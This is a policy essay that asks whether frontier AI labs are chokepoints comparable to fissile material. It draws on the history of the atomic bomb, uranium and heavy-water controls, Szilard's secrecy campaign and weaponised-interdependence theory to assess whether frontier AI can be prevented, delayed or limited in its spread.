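# Chokepoints and Dispersed Contributors in Dual-Use Technology: Nuclear and Other Histories as Analogies for Frontier AI

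## The question and the background it needs

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence (AI) are both dual-use technologies, meaning that they have peaceful uses as well as harmful or military ones. They developed in different ways. The atomic bomb of 1945 rested on half a century of physics by people in many countries who answered to no common authority. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in Paris in 1896, James Chadwick found the neutron in Cambridge in 1932, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in 1938. Most of the researchers behind this work had no weapon in mind. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that turned their findings into a bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. AI also has a wide research base, much of it public, but the strongest models come from a handful of companies known as frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic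 and Google.

The heads of the frontier AI labs could all meet in one room, which was never possible for all the people whose work led to the bomb. Does this difference make AI easier to control than nuclear weapons were?

### The argument in four premises

The case for answering yes goes roughly like this:

1. A technology with many dispersed contributors (people or teams in different places, under no common authority) is hard for any of them to stop.
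2. Control has worked where a necessary input was in few hands.
3. Frontier AI depends on a few labs.
4. So those labs, or whoever governs them, can control it.

The fourth premise doubles as the conclusion. All four are open to dispute.

The claim that scattered contributors cannot stop a technology depends on replaceability, which is how soon others would supply what one contributor withholds. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr and others kept building something that they thought could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons eerily close to those that AI developers give now, and he thinks it "extremely likely" that people will build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if it is feasible at all. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion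 piece of December 2026, draws the opposite lesson from the same project, that scientists have "considerable influence and agency". The two readings are partly compatible, because a physicist could refuse to work on the bomb and lobby a president about it, yet have no say over whether somebody else would do the work instead.

The main support for the claim about necessary inputs is the small number of nuclear states. Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* notes that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons escaped secrecy quickly and that even countries of modest means could use it, yet only nine countries have the bomb. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have kept the weapons from spreading. Scarce material is the obvious candidate, but it can't be the full explanation, because several countries gave up for other reasons. Digi24, a Romanian news site, gives examples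 in its summary of a Foreign Affairs article, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* ("The atomic bomb is not a model for governing AI"). South Korea and Taiwan gave up under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost.

The number of labs frontier AI depends on varies with how capable a system must be to count. The former US ambassador to NATO Ivo Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, speaks of "two or three companies" building the most powerful systems. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them (Anthropic), writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Both can be right, because very few companies can build the best model in a given month, but more can build a powerful one. As methods spread and chips get cheaper, more companies become able to match this month's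 best model.

There is already one clear case of a government controlling a frontier lab. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, a report in The Straits Times, calls this the first time any government had made a company withdraw a frontier model. Two weeks later Washington let a limited group of American partners use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to very few customers and agreed to let the government vet them one by one. These events are decent evidence that a state can control what a lab on its own soil sells, but much weaker evidence that it can control the technology, since the order did not stop anyone else from building a similar model.

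The four premises skip a step between the second, which is about an input, and the third, which is about companies. That step holds only if the labs are for AI roughly what uranium and plutonium are for bombs: a chokepoint, something that every workable route needs and that someone can watch and withhold. A few companies are ahead today in making the strongest models, but it doesn't follow that nobody could do without them.

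### What a bomb needs

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the right kind of uranium, the nucleus breaks in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The operators of a power reactor hold the reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more, while in a bomb each fission leads to closer to two. Eighty doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in total, turn one fission into about 10²⁴ and use up around a kilogram of uranium.

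Natural uranium cannot sustain such a reaction because about 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can. The two are chemically alike, so a plant has to separate them by a difference in mass of little more than 1 per cent, which is slow and takes a lot of equipment. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent.

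The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate it from the used fuel without sorting atoms by mass. The United States took both routes during the war and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

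A bomb needs only a small amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the two main fissile materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure for the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. But large plants produce both materials, and inspectors can weigh, seal and count them.

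Enrichment is also the standard example of dual use in the nuclear field. The machines that enrich uranium for power station fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and the operator needs no new science to do this.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier AI model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine its output for any given input. At the start of training, the numbers are random. The training program gives the model a passage of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process for trillions of tokens. Afterwards, developers train the model further on tasks they can score,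 such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and strengthen the tendencies that led to good scores.

All this takes processing power, or compute, and the amount is easy to estimate for the first and traditionally largest stage. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for every weight and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published its training figures, which frontier labs seldom do for their newest models. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on up to 16,000 specialised chips at a time.

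The finished model is far easier to store and run than that effort suggests. Its weights take up about 800 gigabytes, so they fit on a single hard drive, and one server with eight good chips can run a slightly compressed copy. Anyone with the file has the model, so a thief can steal it by copying the file and leaving the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium means removing it.

Who gets the file therefore matters a great deal. Meta put the weights of Llama 3.1 online for download, which makes it an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded such a model, its maker cannot recall the copies. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, run the models in data centres, and let customers send questions over the internet. A company that works this way can cut a customer off within minutes, and Washington's order of June 2026 relied on this ability.

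In AI, the example of dual use comes from computer security. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps maintainers fix them and intruders exploit them, and the search is the same in both cases. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats an earlier version of Mythos as proof that frontier models now pose real risks of this kind. According to an essay in *War on the Rocks*, Anthropic responded by sharing Mythos at first only with trusted users, so that they could patch the weaknesses.

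Many writers on AI policy focus on chips rather than on labs or model weights. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several compare the role of advanced chips to that of fissile material in nuclear control. They do so because chips are physical objects that few firms can supply, while data and algorithms are neither physical nor scarce. Export controls have also been far less effective on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*.

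### Who makes the comparison

AI executives and government officials, not just scholars, compare frontier AI to nuclear technology, for quite different purposes.

Some people who compare AI to nuclear technology want to speed up AI development and take the bomb programme as their model. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2"; War on the Rocks quotes both. Others want restraint and take as their model the nuclear inspectors who came later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and colleagues have argued for an international regulator on the scale of the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes their proposal and rejects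 it.

People quote Amodei's remark most often, though not always correctly. In June 2026 he wrote that there "may come a time" when the most powerful systems look less like airplanes or cars and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". For now, he prefers the comparison with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants mandatory testing and a government with the power to block a release that fails it. Daalder keeps the "may" when he retells this, but Digi24 makes the claim much bolder by dropping it and reporting that Amodei described today's strongest models as nuclear materials.

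On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told an audience in Washington that it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of today's frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times took the speech as a tacit defence of the government's hard line on releases. That policy was already in force when he spoke, with Fable 5 still offline, and the comparison had become part of the case for it.

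### Three things that control can mean

In this debate, controlling a technology can mean preventing it, delaying it, or limiting who has it. AI researchers also talk about losing control of a model that acts against its operators' wishes, which is a separate problem.

Preventing a technology means ensuring that nobody ever builds it. Between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists hoped to prevent the atomic bomb, but they failed.

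Delay is a more modest aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wants to give work on preventing harm time to keep up, not to stop development, and he expects progress will still seem fast. The value of such a delay depends on what people do with the time. It is also hard for one company to achieve alone. Suppose a lab leads its nearest rival by six months and pauses for a year while the rival carries on as before. The rival catches up after six months and then moves ahead, so the world gains at most half a year. If all the leading labs pause together, the most the world can gain is the group's lead over the next developer outside it.

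Nuclear non-proliferation tries to limit who has a technology, and its record is respectable. Digi24 reports that in 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 states could become nuclear powers within a decade. More than sixty years later, there are nine. In AI, Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. His proposal to let governments block unsafe releases also limits who has the technology rather than whether it exists, since a lab whose model fails its test and stays off the market still has the weights.

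In practice the three overlap. A chip embargo limits who has advanced AI if it holds permanently, but only delays the excluded country if that country learns to make its own chips after five years.

The four-premise argument shifts between these meanings. Its opening claim, that dispersed contributors cannot stop a technology, is about prevention, but its evidence that control has worked is nearly all about limiting who has the bomb. Its conclusion, that the labs can "control" AI, could have any of these meanings. If it means prevention, nuclear history offers no example of success, because the bomb got built. If it means limiting who has frontier AI, the nine-country record lends it some support, provided that the labs (or something else in the supply chain) are as hard to do without as fissile material. If it means delay, the labs do not have to be indispensable, only far enough ahead.

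## What makes something a chokepoint

The word chokepoint often means little more than a firm or country that is hard to avoid. Comparing uranium with AI labs takes a stricter definition. Something is a chokepoint for a technology if it passes four tests:

1. Every known route to the technology needs it.
2. Substitutes for it are slow or costly to develop.
3. Outsiders can observe who has it or uses it.
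4. Some actor can withhold it.

The first test concerns the routes that exist now, and the second concerns how soon someone could open another. Market share is a poor guide to the second. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that matter: the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to approve a new supplier, existing stocks, and the time it takes to build new capacity. Natural scarcity is also a poor guide. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, yet China produces nearly all of it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from this and similar cases that the concentration comes from who built the processing plants and has little to do with geology.

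Observation matters because the holder of an input has to know whom to refuse and whether anyone it has refused is getting the input from a third party.

Whether anyone can withhold an input depends first on the number of suppliers. According to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a country that gets something vital through a single foreign-controlled channel is exposed to whoever controls it, but nobody holds a chokepoint if there are several channels. That is true only if the suppliers act separately. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) says that a coalition of close allies can hold a chokepoint together, and adds that the holder must be able to hurt the target far more than itself. His clearest example is rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets. China earned about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting rare earths and magnets made from them. Researchers at the US Geological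 Survey estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

A bottleneck, a monopoly and a lead each resemble a chokepoint but fail at least one test. A bottleneck slows everyone down, but nobody controls it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes that every wartime bomb programme needed first-rate scientists, and that no amount of money would have produced many more of them within six years. This shortage was a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint because nobody was in a position to ration the world's scientists.

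Buyers facing a monopoly can still find or make substitutes. China came close to a monopoly in medical masks, supplying the United States with about three-quarters of its masks in January 2020. American shops ran out when China curbed exports, but within a year, Fishman notes, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks.

A lead means having a technology before others get it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from developing its own.

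### The prerequisite tree for the bomb

To find out what every route needs, one has to write the routes down, as Ord did for the atomic bomb in a diagram of its prerequisites. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb, so he could see where different programmes got stuck. Each box is something a programme had to achieve, and he divides some boxes into smaller ones. A programme needs all of the smaller boxes if they are stacked vertically (AND), but only one of them if they are side by side (OR).

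A simplified version fits into three lines:

bomb = commitment AND natural uranium AND [(enrichment AND gun design) OR (moderator AND implosion design)]

enrichment = centrifuge OR electromagnetic separation OR gaseous diffusion

moderator = graphite OR heavy water

Commitment here means major political support, without which nobody could pay for the factories. The first pair in the square brackets gives a uranium bomb. It uses a simple gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. The second pair gives a plutonium bomb. Making plutonium takes a reactor, and a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that starts the chain reaction too early in a gun, so designers have to surround a ball of plutonium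 with shaped explosives that crush it inwards, which proved extremely difficult.

The simplified tree leaves out the discovery of fission and several later steps, such as building the reactor and separating the plutonium from the used fuel. Every bomb depends on fission, so its discovery passes the first test, but Hahn published it almost at once, and after that nobody could withhold it.

Ord's diagram lists natural uranium three times, once under the uranium bomb and once under each type of reactor. Because it appears on every branch, moving it to the top does not change the logic.

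The three lines allow five complete routes. Three of them lead to a uranium bomb, one for each method of enrichment, and two to a plutonium bomb, one for each moderator. A cut set is a set of prerequisites whose removal blocks all five. To find the cut sets, swap every AND in the formula for an OR and every OR for an AND, and read each item as missing instead of present. There is no bomb if commitment is missing, or if uranium is missing, or if something is missing from both branches in the brackets. Leaving out sets that contain more than they need, this gives six:

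- commitment
- natural uranium
- gun design and implosion design
- gun design, graphite and heavy water
- all three enrichment methods and implosion design
- all three enrichment methods, graphite and heavy water

Removing either commitment or natural uranium blocks every route. Removing a single enrichment method blocks very little, because a country denied gaseous diffusion could still use the other two methods or the plutonium branch. The last set on the list amounts to denying a country fissile material by any method, which is roughly what non-proliferation policy later attempted.

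Being a cut set satisfies only the first test. Commitment was necessary. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years, under a committee whose head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. In the three years after Washington fully committed, it spent more than a hundred times as much. But a government can withhold only its own commitment. Outsiders have to persuade or threaten it, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan, and this targets the desire for a bomb, unlike supply-side controls. Nor could anyone make use of the cut sets that include the gun design, because the design was too easy to work out.

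The diagram has limits, some of which Ord points out. It doesn't show the order of the steps, or cases where one prerequisite makes another easier without being strictly necessary. For example, a heavy water reactor needs only one or two tonnes of uranium, compared with about 50 for a graphite reactor, so a country with plenty of heavy water needs far less ore. OR is also too crude for enrichment. Late in the war the Americans found that each method worked best at a different stage and ran them in series, so losing one would have delayed the work without blocking it. The diagram also includes only routes that somebody has thought of. Ord could include the centrifuge because he had seventy years of hindsight. The American, British and Soviet programmes abandoned it, and engineers got it to work only after the war.

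### Uranium ore

Natural uranium was the best candidate for a chokepoint in the 1940s, and the American and British governments treated it as one. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore around the world. In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights from Belgium to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's Nuclear Museum. It also bought thorium, because a reactor can turn thorium into another fissile isotope, uranium-233. By the end of the war the two countries controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord's figures.

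The Trust's chairman was Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project. On 3 December 1945, in a secret letter to the secretary of war, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, he estimated how long this control might last. His figures depend heavily on how far ahead he looked:

| Uranium deposits | Trust countries and British Empire | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
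| Large, lower-grade, ready for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade, ten or more years ahead, at any cost | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

Groves told the secretary that there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium. At a meeting that month, the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body above the Trust, noted his letter and reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. Judging by its minutes, the members may not have been more worried because they heard that the low-grade Soviet ore would need "a revolution in extraction technique" and that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

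The absence of evidence about Soviet geology meant little because Western surveyors could not go and look, so the ore failed the observation test in the country that mattered most. Soviet scientists had been prospecting for radioactive minerals since early in the century, starting from a radium mine in Central Asia, and *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) traces the Soviet bomb back to that work. The Americans and British could refuse to sell Congolese ore, but they could not withhold ore that the Soviet Union mined itself. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves wrote his letter.

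Control of the ore still caused some delay. Ord counts uranium as a real constraint on the Soviet programme. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. But in the long run there is too much low-grade ore in the world for anyone to control, and a government that wants a bomb badly enough will pay for extraction that no mining company would consider.

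The 97 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because denying somebody a weapon depends on how the remaining supply compares with what one determined buyer needs. Cutting off 90 per cent of an input can be enough to damage a large economy, because the remaining tenth would meet little of its needs. A bomb programme needs comparatively little. Groves assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project, and his Trust secured even Portuguese deposits that would have supported no more than "extensive experimental work".

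### Heavy water

Heavy water is water whose hydrogen is a heavier isotope, deuterium. It is a minor item in the tree, one of two possible moderators in one of two branches, but it became nearly a chokepoint for Germany because of a mistake.

German physicists underestimated how well graphite slows neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it as a moderator. The correct American result stayed unpublished. British physicists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them. Ord observes that graphite's quality should not have been hard to determine, but once a programme had a wrong figure, it saw little reason to measure again. Without graphite, the German programme depended on heavy water, and the world's main heavy-water plant was in Norway. Germany captured the plant when it invaded Norway, and the Allies then sabotaged it repeatedly and destroyed its stocks.

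With graphite ruled out, heavy water is a cut set of its own only if the uranium branch is closed too, and the Germans had probably closed it by mistake. A uranium bomb has to work with fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat drives the material apart before much of it has reacted, and the evidence suggests that the German programme never considered a fast-neutron bomb. Given both mistakes, every route the Germans could see went through heavy water. Its production was also observable because there were so few plants, and the Allies could destroy heavy water even though they could not refuse to sell it.

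The effect of the sabotage is uncertain. Ord thinks it is unclear whether enough heavy water reached Germany for a plutonium programme. The programme had other problems, including only moderate political support and an inefficient arrangement of the uranium in its test reactors. The Allies' advantage was fragile in any case, since one careful measurement on a purer block of graphite would have ended it.

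The Soviet programme made a different mistake with a similar effect. Its physicists considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator form a uniform mixture, and in 1940 they correctly calculated that such a reactor needs enriched uranium. They therefore believed that both routes to a bomb required enrichment. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then almost immediately found that a reactor could work without enriched uranium if the uranium was arranged as lumps in a lattice.

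Whether something is a chokepoint depends on the routes open to a particular country at a particular time. Heavy water was a chokepoint for Germany until 1945 but never for the United States. High-grade uranium ore was a partial chokepoint for the Soviet Union in the mid-1940s and for hardly any country later. A claim that an input is a chokepoint is incomplete unless it specifies who needs the input, who can withhold it and for how long.

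### Weaponised interdependence

In international relations, the standard account of chokepoints concerns trade and finance more than weapons. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that many global networks run through a few hubs. Businesses create these hubs because a large network is cheaper to run from the centre and more useful to each member. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

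Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It began carrying messages in 1977, when it served about 500 firms. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank without access to it could hardly do business abroad. SWIFT is based in Belgium, so the United States needs European agreement to shut a country's banks out.

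Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from the power of a large market, and from one country's dependence on another for a particular good. Besides a central position, they require that the state have jurisdiction over the hub and have domestic institutions that allow it to act. Much of the internet's traffic runs through American companies and cables, and American intelligence agencies collected a great deal from it. But Washington lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off, so under the four tests the United States could observe but not withhold. Oil also fails the tests, because buyers can turn to many sellers and no single point controls the market. A shipping route can still be a chokepoint when its cargo is not. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2026 Iran used cheap drones and missiles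 to frighten most tankers away from it.

Farrell and Newman raise the objection that using a chokepoint destroys it, because everyone who feels threatened starts to build a way around it, and they supply some of the best evidence. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by working on wireless. Banks founded SWIFT itself partly because they were afraid of depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. States that are not targets react too. Fishman reports that after American sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries.

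Farrell and Newman reply that leaving a network is hard, because a rival system is of little use until many others have joined it. States therefore tolerate considerable pressure and leave only when staying does them more harm than good. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the same contest and finds that a dominant power can do better by committing itself to limited coercion, because this keeps others in its network. The dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 froze the reserves of Russia's central bank in 2022, which lends the reply some support. The dollar gained that share from the euro, the pound and the yen, whose governments had joined the freeze, so a user who wanted to get away from the dollar gained nothing by moving to one of those currencies. The rise is therefore better evidence for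 acting together with allies than for the strength of any one network.

The model also lends the objection some support. Clayton and colleagues find that power over an input rises disproportionately as the holder approaches control of the whole supply. That power falls just as steeply as the holder's share shrinks, so a target can recover much of its security by finding a modest second source.

The reply is much stronger for networks than for materials. A country that wants to do without the dollar needs many others to switch with it, but the Soviet Union could mine its own uranium without anyone's cooperation. The holder of a material is protected mainly by the time others need to open mines and build plants, and informed estimates of that time can differ widely. Fishman says a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to go from project to production, while the US Treasury secretary, Scott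 Bessent, has said that the United States can break China's hold on the rare-earth supply chain in two years.

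## How the knowledge behind the atomic bomb spread, and what secrecy achieved

Between 1896 and 1938, researchers in at least seven countries contributed knowledge that the atomic bomb would need, and they usually published it as soon as they could. The American and British governments could try to buy up the world's uranium, but nobody could have controlled the physics that way because most of it was already in journals.

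### From radioactivity to fission

Becquerel noticed in Paris that uranium gives off radiation spontaneously. Marie and Pierre Curie, also in Paris, discovered two far more radioactive elements, polonium and radium, in 1898. In Montreal a few years later, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy worked out that a radioactive atom turns into an atom of a different element. By 1911 Rutherford was in Manchester, where he concluded that almost all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny nucleus.

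Teams in three countries contributed to the discovery of the neutron. In 1930, Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker in Germany found that beryllium gives off unusually penetrating radiation when alpha particles hit it. In January 1932, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported from Paris that this radiation could knock protons out of paraffin wax, but they mistook it for gamma rays. James Chadwick saw their paper in Cambridge, did his own experiments and announced the neutron the following month. Because a neutron has no electric charge, nuclei do not repel it, so physicists could now use neutrons to penetrate the nuclei of heavy atoms.

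Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934. They split uranium atoms without realising it and thought they had made new, heavier elements. Fermi won a Nobel prize partly for this supposed discovery. That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she had no proof and few people took notice. Hahn and Strassmann identified the fragments in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner, a colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked in Denmark, explained the physics within weeks.

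None of these people could have held the science back for long. If Chadwick had kept his discovery of the neutron secret, the Joliot-Curies could have made it themselves, because they already had the apparatus and the puzzling result. Fermi's laboratory was producing fission in 1934, but by luck nobody recognized it for four years. Had Fermi understood his results at the time, governments could have started on a bomb well before the war. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the Hungarian physicist was later glad he had not looked for a chain reaction while he lived in Britain, because Germany might have had the bomb first if he had.

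### How often people had the same idea

Szilard fled Germany for London in 1933 and thought of the neutron chain reaction there, five years before anyone knew of fission. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. Neither published it, though Landau mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped start the British bomb programme.

News of fission broke in January 1939. According to Ord, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction in uranium within about a week. The blog essay *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* points out that scientists in Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan and Britain also realized independently that a bomb might be possible.

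The rate at which people are known to have had the idea seems to have risen several hundredfold, from two people in six years to three in a week. These numbers are tiny, though, and they leave out anyone who had the idea and told nobody.

Before fission was discovered, the idea of a chain reaction was easy to keep secret, but doing so had little point. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard's scheme needed a nuclear reaction nobody knew existed. Szilard expected a much gentler reaction than fission and wanted to start his search with elements far from uranium in the periodic table. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable. In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article based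 on the physicists' letters and on interviews, Weart says they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

After the discovery of fission, there were strong reasons for secrecy, but the people who would have had to keep the secret were no longer a small group. Szilard had foreseen this in 1935, when he complained that people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The period when secrecy was both clearly justified and still possible lasted about a week, and a bad cold kept Szilard from acting for part of it.

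A good physicist could think of the chain reaction in an afternoon, but finding out whether fission releases enough neutrons to sustain one took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and a reason to look. Weart found that only two groups were doing such experiments in early 1939, one under Joliot-Curie in Paris and one with Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York. Both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were working hard on the question. They therefore thought they were far more replaceable than they were, and keeping their results secret seemed pointless.

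### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard's earliest attempt at control was a patent. According to the research group AI Impacts, he applied for one on the chain reaction in 1934, and by 1936 he had got the British armed services to take it over and keep it secret. Historians disagree about his purpose, though the patent achieved neither of the aims they suggest. Weart thinks he wanted some control over how people used the idea, while Wellerstein thinks he wanted military officials to read the patent and pay for research.

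Szilard tried again when he heard about fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the matter, and in March they reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons.

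The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!" But German troops had now marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi gave way when Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted him. He asked the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to hold back the Columbia papers.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would go on sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a team in Washington agreed to join, and Niels Bohr drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen, although he doubted the plan would work.

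The Paris team rejected the proposal to withhold publication, replying that it was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington team had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons were of a different and harmless kind, but the French published anyway. Their paper of 22 April put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and by the end of the month the German war office had a secret project.

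Weart says the plan came "within an inch of success". That is fair for this one measurement, since only Paris and Columbia had made it and Columbia was willing to wait, but it is much harder to believe of the wider pact. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed the scientific credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, so far as they knew, came from two refugees, or that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. Any one laboratory could end the secrecy by publishing. If five laboratories each had a four in five chance of withholding their results, all five would do so about a third of the time.

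Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940, with Europe at war. In February he withheld his own paper on reactors. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determines whether graphite can serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the answer secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to.

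In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the Physical Review to delay publication.

Despite the campaign, on 15 June the journal printed a paper by two Berkeley scientists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, on making neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The two had not realized that their work was relevant to fission. The paper irritated British scientists so much that their embassy officially protested, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter on the history of American government secrecy.

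Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then set up a committee, with the agreement of journal editors, to read American papers on fission before publication and withhold the sensitive ones. The government had no part in this. The nearest it had come to a policy was an admiral's remark in April that the physicists might censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium the following winter, but its letters to the Physical Review were not published until after the war (Inference). In April 1946 the journal received a statement that the army now wished "to modify the existing secrecy restrictions" (reproduced in APS News, 2024).

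### Whether the secrecy slowed Germany

Graphite is the strongest example in favor of Szilard's push for secrecy. German physicists made their own measurement of carbon, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, with the consequences described above. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Ord says Szilard's intervention probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water.

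But Ord also gives the strongest reason for doubt. Soviet physicists published correct measurements for graphite in the Physical Review in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have overlooked an American paper too, although one by Fermi would have been harder to miss.

Withholding Turner's letter gained only about two months against Germany. Weart calls the letter a possible "essential clue" for the Germans, but by Ord's dates their physicists had worked out the same idea by July 1940. Withholding it may have gained more against the Soviet Union, which did not learn of the plutonium route until 1943. Even that is uncertain, because the neptunium paper was in print for most of the three years before Soviet scientists saw why it mattered.

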